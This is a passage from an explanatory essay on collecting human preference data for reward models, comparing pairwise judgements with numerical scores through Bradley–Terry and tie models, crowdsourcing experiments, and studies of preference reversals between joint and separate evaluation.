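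Neither gap has a finite estimate. The chance of 100 wins in a row is less than 1% with a gap of 3, 51% with a gap of 5 and 99.5% with a gap of 10, so a larger gap always fits better. Hunter describes the general case. If everyone in one group beats everyone they meet from another group, doubling the first group's p values always improves the fit. Programs can avoid infinite strengths by capping them or pulling them towards zero, but then the estimated gap for a unanimous result depends partly on how they do this.

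Gaps are also unreliable when annotators nearly all agree. If one of 100 annotators switches sides and A's wins fall from 99 to 98, the gap drops from 4.6 to 3.9. If A's wins fall from 55 to 54, the gap only drops from 0.20 to 0.16. Thurstone gave less weight to extreme proportions for this reason.

If a pair has only one label, there is no disagreement to count, so the reward model must estimate the gap between the two rewards from similar pairs. The formula limits how strongly one label pushes the rewards apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of this push as one minus the predicted chance of the correct choice. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response is 2 ahead, and 0.02 when it is 4 ahead. Because the push never reaches zero, a model that trains on the same pair many times can keep widening the gap without new evidence.

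Disagreement can also come from the judges. If tired annotators sometimes choose at random, A might win 60 comparisons in 100 instead of 73. The estimated gap would fall from 1 to 0.4, although the responses haven't changed. Differences in taste have a similar effect. A joke that half the readers love and half hate may split the votes evenly with a bland one, and the model will give both the same strength. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements only if the group wasn't "split in some curious way" over particular features of a specimen.

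### What the models assume

Both models give each response a single strength, however many qualities annotators care about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that an answer may be safe but unhelpful. Its strength has to cover both safety and helpfulness. If annotators decide some pairs on accuracy and others on style, the strengths mix the two in proportions that depend on which pairs the researchers collected.

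Giving each option a single strength makes preferences *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. The Bradley–Terry model also determines how often A beats C, because the odds multiply. With strengths of 2, 1 and 0, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that A beats B and the same that B beats C, so the odds that A beats C must be about 7.4 to 1.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, with 70% agreement each time. A model that gives each response a single strength fits these results best by making all three equal. It then predicts an even split for every pair, which is wrong for all of them. Experiments with judge models have found circular preferences like these.

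A single circle is weak evidence against the model, though. Only a circle that persists over many judgements is a problem. With strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and one comparison per pair, chance alone produces a circle about 13% of the time. Edwards likewise considers three chess masters who played a series of pools in Paris in 1821. A player won a pool by beating both opponents, so a circle meant the pool had to be replayed. From the recorded winners, Edwards estimates that this happened in about 15% of the pools.

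The comparisons must also be *connected*, so that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. If annotators compare essays only with essays and poems only with poems, each group's scores have their own zero point, and nothing shows whether the best poem is better than the worst essay. This happened in the Australian example, where no comparison linked the two prompts. Different prompts are less of a problem when researchers rank models rather than answers, because the same models appear on many prompts. In an experiment on guessing people's ages from photographs, Shah and colleagues couldn't estimate strengths from the comparisons because the photographs weren't all connected.

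Some connected designs give much more accurate estimates than others. If annotators compare each item only with the next one in a row, errors build up along the row. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of judgements, the total squared error then grows at least with the cube of the number of items. It grows only with the square if annotators compare every pair, or if they compare every item with one common item. A developer with a hundred responses could therefore compare them all with a single reference response and match the accuracy of comparing every pair, up to a constant factor. If the quality of that reference is known, it can also serve as an anchor.

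### Ties as closeness

Neither original model has a place for ties. The two best-known extensions add a third outcome, and Hunter gives the formulas for both.

Rao and Kupper (1967) start from the limits of perception. A judge estimates the difference between two items, with some error, and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold α. To win, an item has to overcome the threshold:

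P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j − α)))

The chance that j wins comes from the same formula with i and j swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If α is zero, there are no ties and this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

Davidson (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. If d is the gap s_i − s_j, then

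P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. The rest of the probability goes to the two items in the same ratio as in the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't keep that ratio.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, choose settings that make two equal items tie half the time. In the notation used here, these settings are α = ln 3 and ν = 2. The chance of a tie then depends on the gap as follows.

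| Gap in strength | Tie, Rao–Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

In both models, the probability of a tie depends only on the gap between the two responses' strengths and is highest when that gap is zero. Responses with strengths of 102 and 101 are as likely to tie as responses with strengths of 2 and 1. A tie is therefore evidence that two responses are close in strength, whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

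Treating ties as a sign that two answers are nearly equal is appropriate if annotators use ties that way. But if "both" and "neither" mean that both answers are acceptable or that neither is, they can hide a clear preference. If a researcher codes them as ties, either model will still treat the two answers as nearly equal.

Statisticians also disagree about how much a tie should count. Edwards discusses the statistician David's objection that, when Davidson's model is applied to only two players, the estimated gap between them depends on their wins alone, however many games they draw. Suppose one player wins 48 games and loses 24, with no draws. Davidson's model estimates that player's strength, p, as twice the opponent's. If the player instead wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is still 48 to 24 when a draw counts as half a win, but the model makes the player four times as strong.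 Edwards finds this undesirable, since many draws suggest that the players are close. The proposed remedy is to estimate the strengths first and the tendency to draw afterwards, so that the tendency to draw doesn't affect the strengths.

### A good pair and a bad pair with the same labels

When researchers merge "both" and "neither" into a tie, they lose information that even a perfect tie model couldn't recover. Suppose annotators judge independently whether A and B are acceptable. In a good pair, they accept A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. In a bad pair, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Both pairs then produce "A" 18% of the time, "B" 8% and a tie 74%, although the ties are mostly "both" in the good pair and mostly "neither" in the bad one.

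| Label | Good pair (0.9 and 0.8) | Bad pair (0.2 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Only B | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Tie (both or neither) | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With four labels, the pairs are easy to tell apart. After merging "both" and "neither" into ties, both pairs have 18% wins for A, 8% wins for B and 74% ties. More judgements would only make those three percentages more precise. Someone who knew that the judgements were independent could narrow the original chances to two solutions, 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, but couldn't tell from the merged data which was right. Discarding the ties doesn't help, because A then wins 69% of the remaining judgements in both pairs.

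If the labels are kept separate, adding "only A" to "both" gives A's acceptance rate, which is 0.90 in the good pair and 0.20 in the bad one. This holds even if the judgements aren't independent. They probably aren't, since a strict annotator is likely to reject both responses, but that changes only the values in the table.

A zero point could come from treating the minimum standard as a third competitor, which a response must beat to be acceptable. In the example, the Bradley–Terry formula then places the good responses 2.2 and 1.4 above the standard and the bad ones 1.4 and 2.2 below it. The gap between A and B is 0.8 in both pairs. The labels "only A" and "only B" are enough to estimate that gap, because the logarithm of 0.18/0.08 is 0.8. The labels "both" and "neither" are needed to show whether the pair is above or below the standard.

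### What training does with ties

The usual penalty for training a reward model needs a chosen and a rejected response, so it can't use ties, and many developers discard them. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, who kept pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. Discarding ties wastes judgements that somebody paid for. If the ties include "both bad", it also removes the evidence that the model failed on those prompts.

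Another option is to make annotators choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyze what happens when annotators who would have called a tie pick at random instead. Half the ties then go to the weaker response, which makes the two look closer than they are. With the Rao–Kupper setting above, a true gap of 1 produces 48% wins, 11% losses and 42% ties (rounded). Splitting the ties evenly gives the stronger response 68% of the choices, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model converts to a gap of 0.77. At this setting, very small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51.

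Liu and colleagues' result depends on the coin-flip assumption. Annotators with a slight preference may follow it when they have to choose, and a forced choice then adds information. The researchers also couldn't test their method on ties labelled by people, because so few datasets contain them. They had language models label the ties instead, and found that training with the tie model gave better results than ordinary training.

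Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO has to treat one member of each tied pair as the winner, and adding these pairs made the translations worse, as it also did with summaries. When they used Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula instead, they could add the ties without this loss.

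Training on a win increases the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, while the tie formulas push the gap towards zero. In DPO, a gap of zero means the language model keeps the starting model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. This is sensible if the responses are equally good. If they are equally bad, the developer would want both to become less likely, but a tie provides no training signal for that. The tied translations could be of any quality, so the method would treat two good translations and two bad ones alike.

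### Noise per judgement

If comparisons lose the zero point and most of the information about gaps, scores may always seem the better choice. The mathematical argument for this uses the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't add information to it. You can work out which of two responses is higher from their scores, but you can't recover the scores from the winner. A score from 1 to 100 can carry more than six bits of information, while a forced choice carries at most one.

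However, the inequality applies to data already collected, not to what the same person would have answered to a different question. The argument would work if people compared two responses by scoring each and subtracting, because the errors in both scores would make the comparison noisier than either score. But someone who looks at both responses together may notice a difference directly, with less error than two separate scores would have. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports that in most of the tasks given to online workers, direct comparisons contained fewer mistakes than comparisons worked out from scores.

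The same paper has a theorem about when this advantage is enough. Suppose there are *d* items and a budget of *n* judgements. With scoring, annotators score each item n/d times, and each score is the item's true strength plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. With comparison, they compare every pair equally often, and the winner depends on the difference in true strength plus noise with standard deviation σ_o. Shah and colleagues then ask how large an error the best possible method of estimating the strengths makes on the least favourable set of items.

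With *n* judgements spread evenly over *d* items, the average squared error per item from scoring is σ_c² × d/n, where σ_c is the noise level in a single score. For example, with 1,000 judgements and 10 items, each item gets 100 scores, and the squared error is a hundredth of that for one score. When the judgements are comparisons between two items, the error is σ_o² × d/n, where σ_o is the noise level in a comparison, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on how far apart the items' strengths can be, but not on *n* or *d*. The result holds when *n* is large enough.

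Doubling the number of judgements halves the error of both comparing and scoring, and doubling the number of items doubles it. If comparing is more accurate for 10 items and 1,000 judgements, it should still be more accurate with 100 items or a million judgements. Which method is more accurate depends on the noise in a single judgement and the range of the items' strengths. Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few judgements of both kinds on items with known answers to measure the noise, then choosing a method.

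The theorem is a rough guide to that choice, because it proves only that the factor for comparisons lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ is a number that shrinks as the range of strengths grows relative to the noise. If no strength is more than one unit of comparison noise from the average, κ is about 0.022 and the factor could be anything from 0.00002 to 10,000. Comparing is then certain to be better only if a score is at least about 100 times as noisy as a comparison, and scoring only if a comparison is at least about 240 times as noisy as a score. The two noise levels are unlikely to differ that much in real tasks.

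Simulations suggest that the true factor is much closer to the bottom of that range. Shah and colleagues (2015) generated comparisons from Thurstone's model with the same range and noise, and the corresponding factor was at most about 9. If that held generally, comparing would be more accurate whenever a score had more than three times the noise of a comparison, and perhaps at smaller ratios too.

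The theorem makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for judging responses. It assumes that the noise in scores averages zero, so no annotator is lenient or strict, which favours scoring. It also assumes that the true strengths average zero, so the error covers only estimates of how far each item is from the average of its set. Scores could also show that the whole set was bad, but the error does not reflect this advantage.

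## Experiments on whether people compare more easily than they score

In the theorem by Shah and colleagues, the choice between comparing and scoring depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, which only experiments can measure. People are usually said to find comparing easier, which could mean that they compare faster than they score, make fewer mistakes, agree with each other more often, or don't need a shared scale. One of these can be true without the others. For example, annotators who always picked the longer response would be fast and agree perfectly, but make many mistakes.

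### Naming one tone at a time

Psychologists have long tested how well people judge an item on its own. In an *absolute identification* task, people learn a set of items that differ in one quality, such as pitch, and then name each item when it appears alone. Miller (1956) reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*.

In one of them, the psychologist Pollack played single tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, and listeners identified each tone by number. According to Miller, they could take as long as they liked and were told the right number after every answer. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. As a set grows, people's answers carry more information about which item they heard, up to a limit that Miller calls their channel capacity. For pitch, the limit is about 2.5 bits,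 enough to tell roughly six tones apart.

The tones in these sets were far apart in pitch. If five tones cover Pollack's range in equal logarithmic steps, each has three times the frequency of the one below, a gap of more than an octave and a half. Most people could easily say which of two such tones was higher if they heard one straight after the other. Their difficulty was in remembering which number belonged to which tone.

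Miller listed seven-point rating scales with the seven deadly sins and the seven seas, but suspected that all these sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The number in his title is therefore weak support for using seven points. The limit for tones also may not apply to essays or advice, because responses differ in many ways at once.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, agree that people identify single items surprisingly badly, given how well they can tell the same items apart. They propose that people have no lasting memory of how high or loud each item is. In their account, people judge the difference between the current item and the previous one, then combine it with what they were just told about the previous one. A listener who was told that the last tone was number 3 and thinks this one is two steps higher answers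 5.

Other psychologists dispute this account. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take to make them. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which they thought the model couldn't explain without getting other results wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model could do so if researchers fitted it to individual trials, though it still underestimated the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as evidence against the model.

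If Stewart and colleagues are right, an annotator who scores responses one at a time still compares each response with the previous one, even though nobody chose that one as a comparison. Annotators also don't learn the "right" score after each response, so a mistake in one score could carry over to the next. Researchers can check for this by giving different annotators the same responses in different orders.

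### Seven tasks for online workers

Shah and colleagues directly tested comparing against scoring in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 workers in each experiment to either score items or compare them. The scorers gave each item a number. The comparers saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the larger number. Every worker earned 20 cents and had a good record on the site.

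| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate ten taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimate how much of a box each of 25 circles fills | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Count the misspelled words in eight paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guess the ages of ten people from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
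| Estimate the distance between cities, for sixteen pairs | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Estimate the frequency of ten piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rate the relevance of twenty image-search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

To measure both groups the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. If a worker guessed that one person was 34 and the next was 41, that counted as choosing the second person as older. Two equal guesses counted as half an error, the average for a worker picking at random.

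Five of the tasks have right answers, so an error in those tasks is a wrong choice. The tagline and search-result tasks have no right answers, and their error figures are the share of answers that disagreed with each other. These figures measure agreement rather than how well people judged, since the error would have been zero if everyone had preferred the same bad tagline.

Comparing had a lower error rate than scoring in all seven tasks, but the size of the difference varied widely. Workers who estimated distances in numbers put them in the right order barely more than half the time, while workers who compared them were right 83% of the time. For taglines, the difference was two percentage points. The paper gives no margin of error, and with only about fifty workers in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

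Differences between lenient and strict workers can't explain these results, because each converted pair used two scores from the same worker. Someone who guesses everyone's age ten years too high still puts them in the right order. The extra mistakes must come from people scoring inconsistently or giving two different items the same score. The experiments are good evidence that comparing can reduce mistakes, but they don't test whether it also solves the problem of workers using the scale differently.

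The times are medians for the whole task. People who compared took 27% to 73% as long as people who scored, but they probably also made fewer judgements. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but if each item appeared in only one, sixteen distances required sixteen estimates but only eight comparisons. A comparison of distances then took 10.5 seconds and an estimate 19. For misspelled words, the times were 36 and 66 seconds. A comparison of taglines took longer than a score (50 seconds against 34), and in the other four tasks the two times differed by less than 15%. On this assumption, comparing was clearly faster per judgement in only two of the seven tasks.

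Eight comparisons also provide much less information than sixteen estimates. The estimates put all sixteen distances in order and give a rough length for each, while the comparisons only show which distance is longer in each of eight separate pairs. Sorting sixteen items can take at least 45 comparisons, because there are about 21 trillion possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. At 10.5 seconds each, that is nearly eight minutes. The estimates would take about five minutes, but they gave an order that was hardly better than random.

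Of the seven tasks, judging taglines is the closest to judging a model's responses, because taglines are short texts without a right answer. It is also the task where comparing helped least, in both error and time. Comparing helped most with distances between cities, where scorers had to estimate the number of miles while comparers only had to decide which distance was longer.

### Combining the answers of five workers

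Researchers usually combine several people's answers, so Shah and colleagues also tested the combined results on three tasks with known answers. In each of 100 trials, they drew five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated every item's value from each group, fitting Thurstone's model to the comparisons. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) and Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance.

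| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Tau, comparing | Tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The comparisons gave a better order than the numerical estimates on all three tasks. For distances, the comparisons put about 77% of pairs in the right order (a tau of 0.547), and the estimates put about 54% in the right order (a tau of 0.085). Combining five people's estimates hardly helped, perhaps because one wild guess can distort an average, whereas each comparison counts as only one vote.

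Squared error also accounts for the spacing between items. On this measure, scoring did slightly better for misspelled words, but the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between the 100 repetitions.

However, the squared error favours comparison. Before calculating it, Shah and colleagues rescaled each set of estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. This gave the comparisons a zero point and a unit, which they can't provide themselves. It also removed the scores' original zero point and unit, so scorers got no credit for knowing roughly how many miles lay between two cities. The results show which format better recovers the order and spacing of items, but judging whether a response is good enough requires the information that rescaling removed.

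### Judging captions

The tasks on Mechanical Turk mostly involved perception or general knowledge. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to judging responses. Eight people judged how well captions described images, in three sets of ten questions. In the first set, they scored single captions from 1 to 5. In the second, they chose the better match from two images, each with its own caption. In the third, they chose the better of two captions for the same image.

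In Minni and colleagues' experiment, participants took an average of 10.16 seconds for a score, 9.45 seconds for a comparison between two images, and 9.52 seconds for a comparison for the same image. Minni and colleagues conclude that comparing is faster, but they also write that these times show no significant advantage. The gap depends on one slow participant, who took 18 seconds per score. Without that person, the averages are 9.0, 8.9 and 9.1 seconds, respectively.

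Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison involves about twice as much reading, so the decision itself may be quicker. This is plausible and fits a study of paintings they cite, in which scoring took 27 seconds and comparing took 10. But model responses are often much longer than a caption, so the time annotators save on the decision could be small compared with the time it takes to read a second response.

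Participants seem to have agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them. After Minni and colleagues converted the scores into choices, two participants agreed 85% of the time on average. When participants compared captions directly, two of them agreed 95% of the time if the captions were for different images and 90% if they were for the same image.

The 95% is so high largely because the questions were easy. The captions already had average scores from an earlier, larger group of people, and the two captions in these pairs were on average 2.57 points apart on the five-point scale, so a typical choice was between a good caption and a very bad one. Captions for the same image were only 1.16 points apart. The average gap across all possible pairs of the ten captions that participants scored singly is about 1.4 points, so it is much fairer to compare the 85% with the 90%.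 Comparing still does better, even though the 85% leaves out pairs that a participant had scored equally, which were probably some of the hardest. But the 90% comes from ten questions and eight people, and only four of their eighty choices went against the majority.

In the same study, two groups used the same scale differently. The eight participants scored the captions 0.4 points lower on average than the earlier group had, but both groups put the captions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be identical). If each group had scored half of a collection, the half scored by the eight participants would have looked worse just because they gave lower scores. Comparisons within each group would have avoided this.

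Strictness doesn't explain most of the disagreement among the eight participants, though. Their personal averages were all between 2.1 and 2.6, but they sometimes differed sharply on a single caption. One caption got a 1 from three people, a 2 from three and a 5 from two. They probably disagreed about whether the caption was right, and a comparison wouldn't have settled that. All eight agreed on three other captions, giving one a 5 and the other two a 1. But the caption that the earlier group had scored highest got scores from 2 to 5.

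### Scores from customers and comparisons by experts

The two kinds of judgement differed much more in an older study of chatbots. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) analysed 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2018. After each conversation, customers rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to it again. They gave the top score 44% of the time. An expert reviewed fifty of these top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

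Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they could pick the better conversation or say they couldn't tell, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.83). Their choices contradicted the customers' scores in about a third of pairs. They preferred the lower-scoring conversation 45% of the time when the scores were one point apart, but only 16% of the time when the scores were 5 and 1.

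Liang and colleagues take this as evidence against scores, but customers gave the scores and researchers made the comparisons. The customers had no training and no reason to be careful, while the researchers knew the field and one had worked on an Alexa Prize team for over a year. The customers had also taken part in the conversations, which the researchers only judged afterwards. Two trained people might have agreed just as well if they had scored the conversations. A fair test would have had the same people score the conversations and compare them.

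The study does show that a small difference in score means little when the scores come from different people with no common standard. Liang and colleagues also mention internal studies at Amazon in which users gave several conversations the same score but still had a clear order of preference. These users' scores left out some of what they knew, as did those of the strict annotator who gave both wrong boiling-water answers a 1.

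### Answers that are hard to judge either way

Comparing two responses is easy when anyone who reads both can see which is better. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often not the case for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics. An annotator who can't follow a piece of code may judge its style instead. An annotator comparing two long factual answers may miss the single false claim and choose the better-written answer.

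One experiment tested whether people could pick the more accurate of two answers. A language model wrote two long answers to each prompt, and the researchers added factual errors to one of them. Three annotators who weren't experts then compared each pair. They called 18% of pairs a tie, and chose the answer without the added errors in 77% of the rest. Out of every 100 judgements, about 63 were right, 19 were wrong and 18 were ties. The annotators did better than chance, but a reward model trained on their choices would learn from many pairs in which they had preferred the less accurate answer.

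Findeis and colleagues didn't have people score the same answers one at a time, so scoring may be no better. An annotator who overlooks a false date will overlook it in either format. The problem is checking the facts, which comparing doesn't make easier and may make harder, since there are twice as many to check. In such cases, giving annotators a search engine, a way to run the code or more time would probably help more than changing the format.

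### What people say they prefer

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked fifteen practitioners at IBM, such as engineers and data scientists, whether they preferred scoring each output alone or comparing pairs. Each had used both methods in a tool for setting up judge models. Seven preferred scoring, four preferred comparing, and the other four said it depended on the task or that they would like to combine the two.

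People who preferred scoring liked having control over the result and a detailed verdict on each output. One pointed out that even a set of entirely bad outputs can be ranked, and that such a ranking wouldn't help someone judge the model. People who preferred comparing liked it for judging vague qualities. One said that comparing was easier for summaries because what makes a summary good is so abstract, and another was glad not to have to define every level of a scale.

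The study is limited evidence about annotators because its participants labeled few outputs by hand. They wrote criteria for a judge model to apply, then checked whether they agreed with its judgments. Their ratings of mental effort weren't significantly lower for comparing than for scoring. The task made more difference, with summaries harder than questions about company policy. The tool also made the judge model's explanations easier to find for scoring than for comparing, which may have made scoring more popular.

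### Which of the four claims hold

The claim about a shared scale is the safest, because it follows from the comparison format. It matters most when many untrained people each judge a few responses, as Amazon's customers did, and least when a small team has practised with the same examples. Allowing ties or graded labels brings back part of the problem of people using different scales.

People make fewer mistakes when comparing than when scoring if they can sense a difference but struggle to express it as a number, as with circles, notes and distances. The evidence is thinner for text quality. Comparing reduced disagreement a little for taglines and captions, but it doesn't help annotators notice errors they would otherwise miss. In some experiments, comparing reverses the order that separate scores give.

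Annotators probably agree more often when they compare responses than when they score them, though studies that use easy pairs exaggerate the difference. Agreement also matters less than making fewer mistakes, because annotators can all choose the response that sounds more confident and be wrong.

The claim that comparing is faster than scoring is the least certain. Comparing is sometimes much faster, sometimes slightly faster and, for taglines, probably slower. It should save the most time on items like paintings, which are quick to take in but hard to put a number on, and the least when annotators spend most of their time reading.

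### The cost of many pairs

Even if each comparison is quick, there may be many to make. The table shows how long one annotator would need to judge different numbers of responses to one prompt. It is based on the times from the caption study, which were 10.16 seconds for a score and 9.52 seconds for a comparison of captions for the same image.

| Responses | Score each one once | Compare every pair | Compare each with one reference response from the set |
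|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 10 | 1.7 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 13 hours | 16 minutes |

If a comparison takes as long as a score, comparing two responses takes half the time of scoring them, because one comparison replaces two scores. Developers are usually in this situation when they want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. Needing one judgement instead of two probably saves more time than any difference in speed between a single comparison and a single score. With three responses, the two methods take about the same time, and with four or more, comparing every pair takes longer. If comparisons are faster than scores, it takes more responses to reach that point. For paintings, a score took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10, so comparing every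 pair takes longer than scoring once there are seven items.

EvalAssist compares every pair, which is practical because a judge model makes the comparisons and users try out their criteria on a few outputs. Human judges would need a design with fewer comparisons. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing each item with a small, fixed number of others, chosen so that the comparisons link the whole set together well. The error then grows with the number of items at the same rate as when every pair is compared. For a hundred responses, comparing each with four others requires 200 different pairs instead of 4,950.

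The comparisons have to be well spread across the items. If annotators compare every pair within each of two groups of fifty but only one pair across the groups, an error in that one pair shifts a whole group up or down relative to the other. Shah and colleagues advise against this design.

A reward model may need comparisons for only a tiny share of the possible pairs. Minni and colleagues trained one model on scores for 9,988 captions and another on the same number of comparisons, out of about 50 million possible pairs. Kendall's tau between the models' rankings of new captions and people's scores was 0.81 for the model trained on scores and 0.80 for the one trained on comparisons. They derived the comparisons from several people's average scores, so the labels were probably more reliable than one annotator's choices would be.

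Designs that use fewer comparisons make comparing take about as long as scoring, but rarely much less. In their analysis of the design with four partners, Shah and colleagues assume at least 400 comparisons for a hundred responses, which would take 63 minutes at the speed of the caption study. Scoring each response four times would take 68 minutes. With times so close, the better format is the one that gives more accurate judgements on the task.

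## Experiments in which comparing and scoring give opposite verdicts

Asking whether comparing or scoring is more accurate only makes sense if both measure the same thing, and sometimes they don't. Psychologists have known since the early 1990s that people can prefer one item when they see two together but rate the other higher when they see each alone.

Hsee showed this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. He asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were studying music, had planned to spend $10 to $50, and had found a dictionary in a used book store. One group saw both dictionaries and named a price for each. A second group saw only the smaller dictionary, and a third saw only the larger one.

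Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more, though the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.1, so chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten). There was much stronger evidence that the larger dictionary's advantage depended on whether students could see the other one (p < 0.001).

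The only difference between the groups was whether students saw the options together, which psychologists call *joint evaluation*, or saw one alone, which they call *separate evaluation*. All the students answered in dollars, so the reversal didn't come from asking some for a number and others for a choice.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by its cover, while those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries and give that difference more weight.

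Two of Hsee's other experiments tested this. In one, students offered salaries to two programmers who would work in an invented computer language called KY. In the other, students priced two CD players that differed in capacity and sound distortion. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices from both experiments.

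| Option | Average offer, seen together | Average offer, seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 KY programs and a grade average of 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 KY programs and a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with 0.003% distortion that holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with 0.01% distortion that holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
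| The 5-disc player, with the usual range of distortion explained | $222 | $222 |
| The 20-disc player, with the usual range of distortion explained | $186 | $177 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the explanation. Hsee told some students that distortion in most CD players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. A student who saw only the 20-disc player could now tell that its sound was among the worst on the market, and the reversal disappeared.

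Hsee and colleagues also asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar test. Students who knew only that higher scores were better rated her 5.1 on average if she had scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she had scored 1,400. Students who knew that these were the lowest and highest possible scores rated her 3.0 and 8.3. A third group learned only that the average score was 1,250. They rated 1,100 and 1,200 about the same, and 1,300 and 1,400 about the same, but rated the second pair clearly higher, so the average helped them tell good scores from bad but little more.

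Some qualities of a language model's response are easy to judge on their own, and others are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose a user asks for the side effects of a medicine, and one response lists six neatly while another lists nine and misspells a word. An annotator who doesn't know the medicine can see the misspelling but can't tell that six is too few without seeing the longer list. If Hsee's explanation applies here, giving annotators a reference answer should make their scores agree better with comparisons, because the reference serves the same purpose as the range of distortion.

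### Which order to trust

In some of these experiments, people who saw one option at a time were plainly wrong. In Hsee (1998), students who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more highly than other students valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and some broken ones. Students who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which is sensible because a buyer can throw the broken pieces away.

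Hsee and colleagues think that joint evaluation is usually better for this reason, but they describe an exception. A shopper comparing two loudspeakers may buy the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home, with no other speaker for comparison, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still has to look at the speaker. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. People who judge options separately may ignore something important because they can't assess it. Sunstein points out that joint evaluation can lead people to give too much weight to differences that hardly affect anyone's experience.

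Like the shopper at home, chatbot users usually see only one response. A slightly warmer tone that wins comparisons may make no difference to them, but leaving side effects off a list can harm them even if they never notice the omission. Comparison therefore seems the better guide to qualities that matter whether or not the user can perceive them, such as completeness, provided that annotators can recognise those qualities when they see both responses. There is a good case for trusting the separate score for qualities that matter only through the user's impression.

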